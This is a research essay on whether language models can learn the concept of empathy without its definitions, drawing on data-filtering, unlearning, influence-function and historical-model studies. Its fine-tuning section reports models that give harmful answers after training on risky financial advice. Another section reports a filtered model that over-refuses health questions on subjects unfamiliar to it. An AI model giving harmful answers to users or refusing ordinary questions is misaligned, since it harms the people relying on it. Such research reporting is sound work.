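Averaged word vectors cannot give both suitable exchanges higher scores than both unsuitable ones, for the same reason that no straight line could separate replies that match a person's mood from replies that don't. To do so, a direction in a language model would have to reflect how the reply relates to the message. The model might still rely on familiar combinations, such as "gone" with "relieved", so the test should include cases where the usual combination is wrong. For example, the right reply to "The army has accepted my son" depends on whether the parent has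 been hoping for it or dreading it. A model that distinguished those cases would be using what it had read about this particular parent.

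## What removing definitions would test, and what grammar experiments show

To find out which kind of text taught a model a concept, researchers have to remove some of the training text, train a new model on the rest and compare the two models. No test on the finished model alone can show this.

### Five kinds of removal

"Removing the definition of empathy" could refer to at least five different experiments.

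| What researchers remove | What remains | What survival of the concept would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that define empathy | Ordinary uses of the word, and stories about empathic people | The model does not need explicit definitions |
| Every sentence with "empathy" or a synonym | Stories that never name it | The model does not need the word |
| All text that depicts empathic behaviour | Definitions, and uses of the word that describe no case | Statements about empathy, or related concepts, are enough |
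| The words, from the test texts only | The whole training text | The model recognises cases without the words |
| The concept, from a model already trained (unlearning) | Weights shaped by the definitions | The unlearning was incomplete |

Removing every sentence that names empathy from the training data would also remove its definitions, because a definition has to name what it defines. If a model still learned the concept, that would be stronger evidence that it does not need definitions than if only the definitions had been removed. If the model failed to learn it, researchers would not know whether the cause was the loss of the definitions or of the ordinary uses.

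Removing all depictions of empathy is the hardest removal to carry out. A filter based on a list of words would miss a sentence like "He had buried a parent himself, so he let her talk". To catch it, the filter would need something like the concept of empathy.

Cadile's word replacements belong in the fourth row of the table, because the models had already read whatever definitions their training text contained.

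Instead of training a new model without definitions, researchers could try to make an existing model unlearn them. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, mention editing a model's representations as an alternative to retraining, but warn that it may not remove the knowledge completely. A model might also stop generating text about empathy while its activations still distinguish empathic texts from others. Even complete unlearning would show only whether the trained model still needs definitions, and it may have needed them to learn the concept in the first place.

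### Four tests of survival

A concept could survive in one sense and not in another, so the new model needs four tests:

1. **Decoding.** A probe or a difference of means separates empathic texts from others.
2. **New cases.** The same direction works on kinds of situation that played no part in finding it.
3. **Intervention.** Adding or removing the direction changes how empathic the model's replies are.
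4. **Explanation.** The model can name what a story illustrates, or say what empathy is.

Decoding is the weakest test, since classifiers can decode emotions about as well from averages of static word vectors. The test on new cases could follow Lovering and Pavlick, who trained their classifiers on some combinations of shape, layout and edge, then tested them on combinations they had left out. Researchers could similarly hold out all conversations about bereavement.

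The tests are most informative when their results differ. If a model trained without definitions passed the first three and failed the last, that would suggest definitions mainly teach a model how to talk about empathy. If it explained empathy well but ablating the direction did not change its replies, it would have learned something closer to a definition than a usable concept. The explanation test is fair only if the model can still write definitions, so the training text should keep definitions of other words.

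Researchers should also judge the new model against a comparison model, not a perfect score. Lovering and Pavlick gave their image task to 150 people, and the most common answer matched the correct label only 63 per cent of the time. People often confused clean edges with fuzzy ones, but this does not mean they lacked the concepts.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes definitions of empathy from a model's training text and tests what the model still learns about empathy. A sound experiment would train at least two models from scratch, one on text with the definitions removed and one on text with an equal amount removed at random. Without the second model, researchers couldn't tell whether a drop in performance came from losing the definitions or from having less text.

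*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure for experiments of this kind. Researchers choose the test questions, find the training documents relevant to them, change those documents and retrain the model. To save computation, Nadkarni and colleagues start from a saved intermediate version of the model and repeat only one stretch of training. That shortcut would not work for an experiment that removes definitions of empathy, because the saved version would already have been trained on them.

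Deciding how much to delete is harder. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that changing a few tokens isolates one property of the text but may have no measurable effect, while removing whole documents also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics. In one study they cite, deleting every document in which certain pairs of terms occurred together removed 30 per cent of the training data. Deleting single sentences is better for this question, because deleting a whole encyclopedia article on empathy would remove its examples along with its definition.

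Finding the definitions to remove is also hard. A search for "empathy is" would return "Empathy is exhausting", which is not a definition, and would miss "the ability to share another's feelings, or empathy". Some cases are unclear even to a human reader. "She had no empathy, and other people's pain meant nothing to her" describes a person but comes close to explaining the word. Researchers could run the experiment once removing only the clear definitions and once removing the unclear cases too, to see whether those cases affect the result.

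The randomly deleted sentences need to resemble the deleted definitions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a grammar study by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), formed a comparison group by replacing each sentence in the tested group with a random one of the same length and similar word frequency. An experiment on empathy would also need to control for how often the model sees the word. Suppose that 100,000 sentences in the training text contain "empathy" and 5,000 of them define it. Deleting the definitions reduces the model's exposure to the word by 5 per cent, but deleting 5,000 random sentences from a huge corpus hardly affects it. A third model, trained without 5,000 sentences that use "empathy" but don't define it, would separate the effect of losing definitions from the effect of seeing the word less often.

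Every comparison also needs repeating, because two models trained on the same text will differ if they start from different weights. Dai and colleagues trained five pairs of models, with the same starting weights and sentence order within each pair. If the deletions made no difference, all five pairs would still differ in the predicted direction about 3 per cent of the time (1/2⁵ = 1/32). With four pairs, the probability would be about 6 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

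The last requirement is a check for definitions that the filter missed. If a reader checks 10,000 of the 95,000 remaining sentences with "empathy" and finds 6 definitions, there are probably about 57 among all 95,000. Researchers could judge whether 57 could matter by adding 57 definitions of an invented emotion word to the training text and testing whether the model learns the word. Stories and articles written by other language models are a less obvious way for information from definitions to get through, since those models were trained on definitions.

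### Grammar without direct examples

The nearest completed experiments concern grammar. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues removed certain constructions from a model's training text, then tested the model on them. The tests came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing succeeds half the time.

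One pair of sentences begins "Most adults who left Victoria noticed" and ends in either "themselves" or "herself". The model has to connect the pronoun with "adults", although "Victoria" is nearer. The filter for this rule removed sentences in which a word such as "themselves" followed a subject containing a relative clause, like "who left Victoria". It kept simpler sentences, such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves".

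Of the fifteen filters, twelve used an automatic grammatical analysis of each sentence, and three matched surface patterns involving words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or a question. The filters for plurals, passives and agreement between words like "this" and their nouns were narrower. They removed a construction only where it contained words from the tests, so the training text could still include it with other words.

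Dai and colleagues later used the same filters and transformer design, with 8 layers and 67 million parameters, and trained their models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They also rescored the published models that Patil and colleagues had trained on unfiltered text. Those models chose correctly 93.5 per cent of the time between pairs such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and 72.9 per cent of the time when a verb had to agree with its subject despite a distracting noun in a relative clause. Dai and colleagues describe the effect of removing all direct examples of a construction as generally modest. The models must therefore have learned much of each rule from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that bear on the rule without being examples of it.

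### A rare phrase learned from common ones

Misra and Mahowald investigated what that indirect evidence might be for phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English normally puts the number first, as in "five beautiful days", and uses "a" with singular nouns, so these phrases break two patterns. They occurred 2,448 times in a training text of 100 million words, or in about 0.02 per cent of the utterances.

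They trained small transformers with and without those utterances, then tested them on 2,027 examples that people had rated as acceptable and that were absent from the training text. The model had to score each phrase above four faulty versions of it. For "a beautiful five days", these were "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days".

Because deleting text changes how common words are, they did not compare raw probabilities. They scored a phrase C of n tokens as

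score(C) = (1/n) × log [ P(C) / P₀(C) ]

where P(C) is the probability the model gives the phrase after the preceding words, and P₀(C) is the probability from the frequencies of its tokens alone. If a phrase of four tokens has P = 10⁻¹² and P₀ = 10⁻¹⁶, its score is 9.21 / 4 = 2.30. If the deletions halve both probabilities, the score stays the same. An experiment on empathy would need a similar correction, because deleting definitions makes the word "empathy" rarer.

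The models that had seen the phrases were right about 70 per cent of the time, and those that had seen none were right 47 per cent of the time. Even 47 per cent is well above the 20 per cent a model would score by ranking the five versions at random. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, which treats the four comparisons as independent, although all four involve the same correct phrase. Models that only counted sequences of two or four words scored 0.

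When the researchers scrambled the word order of the phrases, as in "five beautiful a days", models trained on the altered text were right 37 per cent of the time on the scrambled order. They were right 43 per cent of the time on the real order, although they had never seen it, so something in the rest of the training text evidently helped them learn it.

To find out what, the researchers also removed other constructions. Removing sentences that treat a quantity as singular, such as "a few days is all we need", made the unseen phrases 36.5 per cent less likely on average. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, even though they look more like the unseen phrases. Deleting a large amount of unrelated text did less damage than deleting the sentences about quantities, so having less text did not fully explain the loss. The related constructions mattered much less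 when the models had seen the rare phrase itself, so direct and indirect evidence could partly replace each other.

The researchers checked the filter thoroughly by the standards of work of this kind. They ran a much broader search, read the results by hand and found 18 examples, of which the filter had caught 17. They then assumed that the filter had missed 300 examples in the whole text. To test whether 300 would be enough to teach a construction, they scrambled the word order of 300 of the real phrases, and the models' results hardly changed. But 18 is a small sample. A filter that finds only three-quarters of the examples could also have caught 17 of these 18, and it would have left about 800 in the text.

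The researchers also split the rare phrases into halves, one with more varied words than the other. Models usually learned the construction better from the more varied half. If the same is true of empathy, a model would learn more about it from a hundred different scenes than from a hundred near-copies of one definition.

### Learning about invented words

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added words that their model had never seen instead of removing real ones. They argue that removing every trace of a real word is impractical, because researchers would also have to remove every word that shares its stem or one of its tokens. For "empathy", that would include "empathic" and possibly "sympathy".

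They added between 1 and 100 sentences about each invented word to 16 million words of Wikipedia, then trained a small model on the text to fill in missing words. They tested, for example, whether the model had learned that a name, written here as Wug, takes "herself" in "Wug has devoted herself".

| Type of evidence | Example of a training sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | Wug has devoted herself |
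| Same structure, different words | Wug is painting herself |
| Different structure | Wug judges her work |

The models learned all seven grammatical properties tested when given direct evidence, though some properties took many more examples than others. When given sentences with the same structure but different words, they learned only about half of the properties, and more slowly. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

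In one case they hurt the model's performance. The sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" shows that "wug" is a verb that takes an object, in this case "what", but "wug" is also the last word. The more sentences of this kind the model saw, the worse it became at choosing "some trees wugged the car" over "some trees wugged". It had apparently learned that nothing follows the word.

These failures show that a model may not draw every inference a person would draw from the same text. But they are limited evidence about how large models learn "empathy", because the model tested was very small, as Oba and colleagues acknowledge, and saw each invented word at most 100 times, in one type of sentence. A large model sees "empathy" far more often and in far more varied contexts.

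The invented words in their main tests were artificial tags, each a single new token. When the researchers instead used natural-looking invented nouns with an ordinary "-s" in the plural, accuracy on agreement between words like "this" and their nouns was about 90 per cent before the model had seen any of the nouns, compared with 47 per cent for the tags. Any experiment that removes words should therefore be designed with the knowledge that familiar pieces of a word can carry information into text from which the word itself is missing.

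### Models with as much text as a child

Linguists have long argued that children master some rules of grammar for which they hear too little evidence, and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested this argument using models trained on 10, 30 or 50 million words, roughly the amount a child hears by age five.

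For each size, they made one version of the text without direct evidence for the rules and another of equal length with that evidence restored at its natural rate. The table shows the accuracy of transformers trained on 50 million words, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Rule | Example of an error | Without direct evidence | With direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a question can ask about | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 72.2% | 76.2% |
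| Forming yes/no questions | Did the man who read the table will leave? | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Matching "himself" and "herself" | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Removing direct evidence had no consistent effect, and accuracy without it was above chance for every rule, even with 10 million words of training text. Direct evidence may still be useful, however. On yes/no questions, the models were barely better than guessing with or without it, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Direct evidence for that rule also made up only about 0.2 per cent of sentences before it was removed.

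The largest difference in the table is for "wanna", and it cannot be due to missing examples of that rule, because the researchers had put back direct evidence only for yes/no questions and pronouns. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing many other questions made the remaining ones with "wanna" relatively more common. A filter aimed at one grammar rule can therefore change performance on another by nearly 10 points, which is a reason to include several comparison models in an experiment on empathy.

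The type of text mattered too. Transformers trained on 50 million words of Wikipedia scored 51.4 per cent on "wanna", a word that encyclopedias hardly use. Encyclopedias have many definitions and few scenes of people comforting one another, while fiction has the reverse. The effect of removing definitions of empathy could therefore depend on how much of each kind of text the training data contains.

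The models also learned less efficiently than children, who master most of these rules between the ages of three and six. After training on 100 million words, the transformers were still close to chance on yes/no questions. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 79 per cent.

### Finding the sentences that matter

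Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help and then remove them. Dai and colleagues searched the whole training text instead, using influence functions. These estimate how much a model's performance on a test would change if one training sentence were missing:

change in test loss ≈ (1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g

Here N is the number of training sentences. The vector g is the gradient of the model's loss on the sentence, which is how much that loss changes with a small change in each weight, and q is the gradient of its loss on the test. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. If we ignore H, the estimate depends on the dot product of q and g. For example, if q is (1, 2), a sentence with g = (2, 1) has a dot product of 4, so training on it also improves the test result, while a sentence with g = (2, −1) has a dot product of 0 and makes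 no difference. Dai and colleagues also divided by a measure of the size of g so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

For each of the fifteen constructions from *Filtered Corpus Training*, the researchers set aside the direct examples and picked out the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the text. They then trained new models without those 60,000 sentences. This lowered accuracy more than removing the comparison sentences did, for every construction and in all five pairs of models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the range was 3 to 44.

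Removing the sentences for one construction mainly affected that construction, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3. The sentences, such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random text did, but they matched parts of the relevant grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random text.

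Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences when Dai and colleagues included them in the ranking. A direct example was still more likely than an average sentence to be among them. For five constructions, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the 60,000 indirect ones. That comparison unfairly favours indirect evidence, because the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random.

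Another limit is that the largest losses were generally on constructions that the models had hardly learned, including one that they got right only 31 per cent of the time. For these constructions, the removed sentences may have helped the models with quirks of the test more than with the rule. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed, though they expect few.

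To study empathy with the same method, researchers could rank training sentences by their influence on a model's choice between an empathic and an unempathic reply, then count the definitions near the top. They would not have to decide in advance what else might matter. But confirming the ranking would take a lot of computing. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models, which took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, and each run would need far more computing for a model large enough to reply sensibly to someone in distress.

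### Why grammar may be a poor guide

The filters in these studies removed examples of a rule but left any sentence that stated the rule. Wikipedia has articles about grammar, so a sentence explaining how reflexive pronouns work could have stayed in the text. This is closer to removing depictions of empathy than to removing definitions of it. A few explanations probably didn't teach the models much, but nobody tested this, because nobody expected a language model to learn grammar from textbooks. People explain empathy in psychology courses, training manuals and advice columns, so definitions could matter more for empathy.

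The studies also used only one of the four tests of survival, which measures whether a model prefers correct sentences it has not seen before. None of them looked for a direction that represents the rule, steered a model along it or asked a model to explain the rule. A model could prefer "themselves" to "herself" in the right places by using many narrow patterns, without a single representation of the rule that researchers could find and remove.

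Grammatical tests have agreed answers, and almost any English sentence provides evidence about word order or agreement. Misra and Mahowald point out that their tests concern the form of a phrase, not whether a model can interpret it. Empathy depends on what people feel and why, which a text often leaves unstated. Stories about feelings are plentiful, though, so a model might well learn from them to tell a caring reply from an indifferent one.

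Ordinary text may be less helpful for distinguishing empathy from similar concepts. Many people use "empathy" and "sympathy" interchangeably, and writers most often insist on the difference when they define the words. A model trained without definitions might learn a general concept of responding kindly to someone's feelings, but not the distinction between sharing a feeling and being concerned about it. Clustering would be too coarse to detect that gap, since it did not separate the two words even in Claude, which has presumably read many definitions of both.

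## What happens when a subject or a word is missing from training

Small models learned many grammatical rules even after researchers removed the direct examples. But when Rathi and Radford removed medical text from a training corpus, models trained on the rest did no better than guessing on medical exams (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026).

### Filtering out medicine

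Rathi and Radford wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of language models, and used medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering discards a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering discards only the medical parts of a page, such as the phrase "insert the catheter".

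The researchers tried token filtering in two forms. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. This difference would matter in an experiment on definitions. Suppose a page says "Empathy is the ability to share another person's feelings. Nurses need it every day." If researchers used only loss masking on the first sentence, the model would still read it while learning to predict the second, and could learn from the connection between them.

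The researchers identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, from which they chose 600 features with medical descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. A less compute-intensive classifier trained on these labels reproduced them on web pages with an F1 score of 0.89. A similar method could find sentences that define empathy, but it would depend on how well the features' descriptions matched what activates them.

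The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. Their scores outside biology and medicine hardly changed, and token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

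Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The researchers measured this by estimating how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation that the filtered model used. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

A factor of 7,000 can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Loss usually falls slowly as computation C grows, roughly as

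loss ∝ C^(−α)

for some small number α. If α were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, using 7,000 times less computation would raise the loss by a factor of 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56. The exam scores are therefore easier to interpret than the computation factor.

The growing gap suggests that larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, did not work out medicine from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn from the few medical passages that a filter misses. They cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training pages.

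They also compared filtering with unlearning by giving both kinds of model medical text and measuring how much each needed to catch up with an ordinary model. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to catch up as the unlearned model did. The unlearned model had started out worse at predicting medical text, so its initial performance understated how much it had retained.

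### Filtering out dangerous biology

A larger experiment, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), gave a similar result for knowledge related to biological weapons. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with the same training settings for filtered and unfiltered text.

The filter had to process more than 400 million documents with little compute. It first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 that are common in discussions of dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. About a tenth of the documents were flagged. The simpler version of the filter discarded all of them, while the other version ran a small classifier on them and kept those it classified as harmless.

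The best combination used the simpler filter for most of training and the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens. The resulting model scored close to chance on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about the targeted knowledge. Its results on tests of general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and word prediction hardly changed, and some improved. The researchers were surprised that discarding so much harmless text did so little damage.

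The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. EleutherAI had Claude write questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as a model trained on unfiltered text when the abstract was in the prompt.

A test of a model trained without definitions of empathy would also need to leave them out of the prompt. If the researchers wrote in the prompt that an empathic reply shows an understanding of the other person's feelings, they would give the model the information they had removed from its training. The model could then succeed by following the prompt rather than by using anything it had learned in training.

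### Why losing a subject is more than losing its definitions

These filters remove definitions of medical and biological terms, but they also remove almost everything else about the subject. Even if a newspaper report about an outbreak at a school never explained what a virus is, document filtering would discard the whole report, and token filtering would delete the parts that mention the illness.

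An equivalent test for empathy would remove definitions, ordinary uses of the word, and stories about people comforting one another. The medical models' failure shows that text about other subjects could not make up for the loss of both medical definitions and other medical text, but it doesn't show whether the models needed the definitions or the other text.

Empathy is also harder to separate from other subjects than medicine is. A model couldn't learn which drug treats malaria from a gardening manual, but novels, letters and online forums often describe how people respond to one another's feelings, usually without naming the response. Removing every page that discusses empathy as a subject would therefore still leave many examples of it in the training data.

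Filtering out empathy may be more like filtering out toxic language than filtering out medical text. EleutherAI notes that filtering seems to work for dangerous biology but not for toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that toxic text is harder for a filtered model to recognise than medical text, because the model has seen the same words in harmless contexts. Most of the words in an empathic reply, such as "sorry" and "hard", are also common in texts unrelated to empathy. The collapse in medical knowledge is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen to empathy.

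### A probe can succeed when the model's knowledge is gone

Although the filtered models had learned almost no medicine, a linear probe on their activations could still distinguish medical tokens from others. It was only slightly less accurate than the same probe on an ordinary model, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

Rathi and Radford think the probe was detecting unfamiliarity. The models were trained on plenty of non-medical text and little medical text, so medical tokens might produce unusual activations even if the models represented nothing about medicine. To test this, they trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers, both of which the filter had removed. The filtered models did worse than ordinary ones, which supports the explanation.

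Of the four tests of survival, the medical models passed decoding and failed explanation. A model trained without text about empathy could do the same. If a probe separated empathic replies from neutral ones, researchers would need to check whether it also separated empathy from something equally unfamiliar to the model. For example, they could remove discussions of both empathy and jealousy from training, then test whether a probe can distinguish the two.

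Even a direction that represents only unfamiliarity can affect behaviour. When the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions but answer others, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as an ordinary model, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. It had apparently learned to refuse questions on unfamiliar subjects. An effect on a model's output therefore doesn't prove that the model has the concept the researchers had in mind.

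### Deleted passages that models still complete

A narrow filter, by contrast, leaves too much behind. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a filter on models with the GPT-2 design. The researchers gave a trained model the first 25 tokens of a training document and counted the passage as memorised if the model continued with exactly the next 25. They then deleted every exact copy of the memorised 50-token passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch.

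The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word. When the researchers used a stricter filter, which also deleted text that shared shorter sequences with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

Most of the surviving completions have ordinary explanations. The training text contained near-copies of the passage or shorter pieces of it, or the passage followed a pattern that the model could continue, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The passages this model memorised included many software licences and other standard notices, which exist in thousands of slightly different versions.

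Well-known definitions have many versions too. Consider these three sentences:

- Empathy is the ability to understand and share the feelings of another.
- Empathy is the ability to understand and share another person's feelings.
- Empathy means being able to understand how someone feels and share it.

Deleting exact copies of the first would leave the other two. A filter for shared eight-word sequences would still miss the third, because it shares none with the first. Liu and colleagues also showed that a model could complete a passage it had never seen after training on text built from small or altered pieces of that passage. A list of known definitions would therefore be inadequate for an experiment on definitions, which needs a filter that recognises when a sentence defines a word.

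Completing a passage tests memory for wording, and the near-copies had supplied most of that wording, so the result does not show that models can reconstruct missing knowledge in general. A model might complete a definition of empathy perfectly without being able to recognise an empathic reply.

### Filtering the conversations used for fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune assistant models on example conversations, which include replies to people in distress. If those examples teach a model to sound empathic, a model trained without them should sound less empathic.

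Rosser and Lee tested this in a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had not been fine-tuned, added a small set of weights, and trained those weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of the full fine-tuning data. They then chose seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, refusing harmful requests, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

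They scored every training example by how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour. They tried several scoring methods, including a linear probe, a language model that read the examples, and influence functions like those in the grammar experiments. They then removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 per cent of examples, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the new models' answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

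For most behaviours, targeted removal of examples reduced the behaviour no more than random removal did. This was true of telling users "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples, roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 2,500 examples did not make the model validate feelings any less. The main exception was refusal, which did fall when the examples selected by the probe or the language model were removed.

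The scoring methods can work when a behaviour comes from an identifiable set of examples. Rosser and Lee checked this by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to remove half of the mixture.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the risky advice removed | Harmful answers afterwards |
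|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0% |

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. The examples might teach these behaviours subtly, across the whole dataset. Or the model might already associate the behaviours with helpful assistants, so any training that makes it act like an assistant brings them out.

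Several results favour the second explanation. Fine-tuning the model only on programming problems still produced most of the behaviours, though validating feelings was less prominent and refusal did not increase. Removing every bold marker from the fine-tuning data did not reduce the model's use of bold type. The model had also gone through mid-training, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on 100 billion tokens that included examples of instructions and replies. Some of the fine-tuning data came from the same source.

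Validating feelings does not fit this explanation well. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off replies just before a behaviour would appear and had models continue them. For most behaviours, the model behaved much the same before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning seemed to have taught it to validate feelings. They could not explain why filtering failed to remove this behaviour. When they started from an earlier version of the model, without mid-training, removing 10 per cent of the examples reduced it somewhat.

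The instructions for the language model that scored the examples may have contributed to the failure. They told it to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference to the user, so it could have given low scores to some of the 50 or so examples that contained the phrase itself. Deleting exactly those examples would be a more direct test. The fine-tuning was also brief, and only 49 per cent of the resulting model's replies were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98 per cent for the published model.

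A habit of saying "your feelings are valid" is much narrower than empathy, and someone could say it without understanding anything about the user. But the experiment shows that removing the examples that most resemble a behaviour may leave the behaviour intact when earlier training has already taught it. An experiment on definitions of empathy would therefore have to filter pretraining and mid-training data as well as fine-tuning data.

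### Models trained only on old text

Historical language models are trained on text from before a word was in use, so researchers don't have to find and delete it. Before "empathy" entered English in 1909, writers generally used "sympathy" for the same range of responses. The new word was based on the German *Einfühlung*, which had been prominent in writing about art and described how a viewer feels their way into a painting or a landscape. A model trained on early uses of "empathy" may therefore learn something different from the modern meaning.

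Three models trained on historical text cover the period before and after the word "empathy" appeared. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875, mostly from Britain. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, trained mainly on books from Harvard's library. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest of the three, which was trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases published before 1930.

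| Model | Dates of the text | Parameters | Size of the training text | Chance to learn the word "empathy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | None |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | About four years of text |
| Talkie | Before 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | About two decades of text |

The word "empathy" probably appears very rarely, if at all, in TypewriterLM's training text, most of which dates from 1800 to 1900. The text used to train all three models should contain "sympathy" many times, along with novels and letters in which people comfort one another. Because it still includes these examples, the three models come closer than the medical models to testing whether a model can learn a concept without its word.

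### Text from after the cut-off

A historical model is useful for this purpose only if later text has not leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how surprising each model found a description of the event and its date:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and date) / length in bytes

For the basic version of TypewriterLM, the average rose from 1.24 before the cut-off to 1.60 after it. A version of LLaMA 3.1 trained on modern text showed no such rise through the twentieth century. The increase is evidence that TypewriterLM learned much less about later events, but a few leaks might not show up in an average.

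The researchers therefore also asked the models to explain individual events and say when they happened. The next table shows how often the conversational versions gave the correct year and some correct information not in the question.

| Model | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |

TypewriterLM's low figure for later events is weaker evidence than Talkie's that the training text left those events out. TypewriterLM could recall only about one in sixteen of the events it was supposed to know, so its training text may also have covered many later events that it could not recall.

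Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to library catalogues, which may list a journal or other series under the year it began. Volumes from long after 1913 can therefore pass a filter based on the catalogue date. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, a fact the researchers found in a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

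This kind of leak could easily affect what a model learns about the word "empathy". The *American Journal of Psychology* began in 1887. If a collection lists all its volumes under that year, the training data could include decades of later articles in which psychologists use and define the new word. Tests based on wars and laws would not detect this. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that modern social values could leak into a model without producing an obvious factual mistake.

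Fine-tuning may also introduce modern ways of expressing concern. Talkie's conversational version learned partly from the judgements of modern language models, which could have rewarded such expressions. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM by building its example answers only from words in a historical passage, plus common words such as "the" and "this". But Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people reviewed them for modern knowledge. The base versions of both models would be safer for testing empathy because they haven't been fine-tuned.

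### What the old models have shown so far

These models have limited ability, so any failure is hard to interpret. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short description, TimeCapsule scored 25.9 per cent, barely above chance. TypewriterLM scored 36.1 per cent and Talkie 49.8 per cent. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on modern text, scored 48.8 per cent. If TimeCapsule failed a test of empathy, the word's absence from its training data would be one of the less likely explanations.

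Part of the problem is the language of the tests. Luo and colleagues selected HellaSwag questions about everyday activities that do not depend on modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite some in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. A letter about a failed harvest would therefore be a fairer test for a model whose training text ends in 1913 than a user's message about burnout at work.

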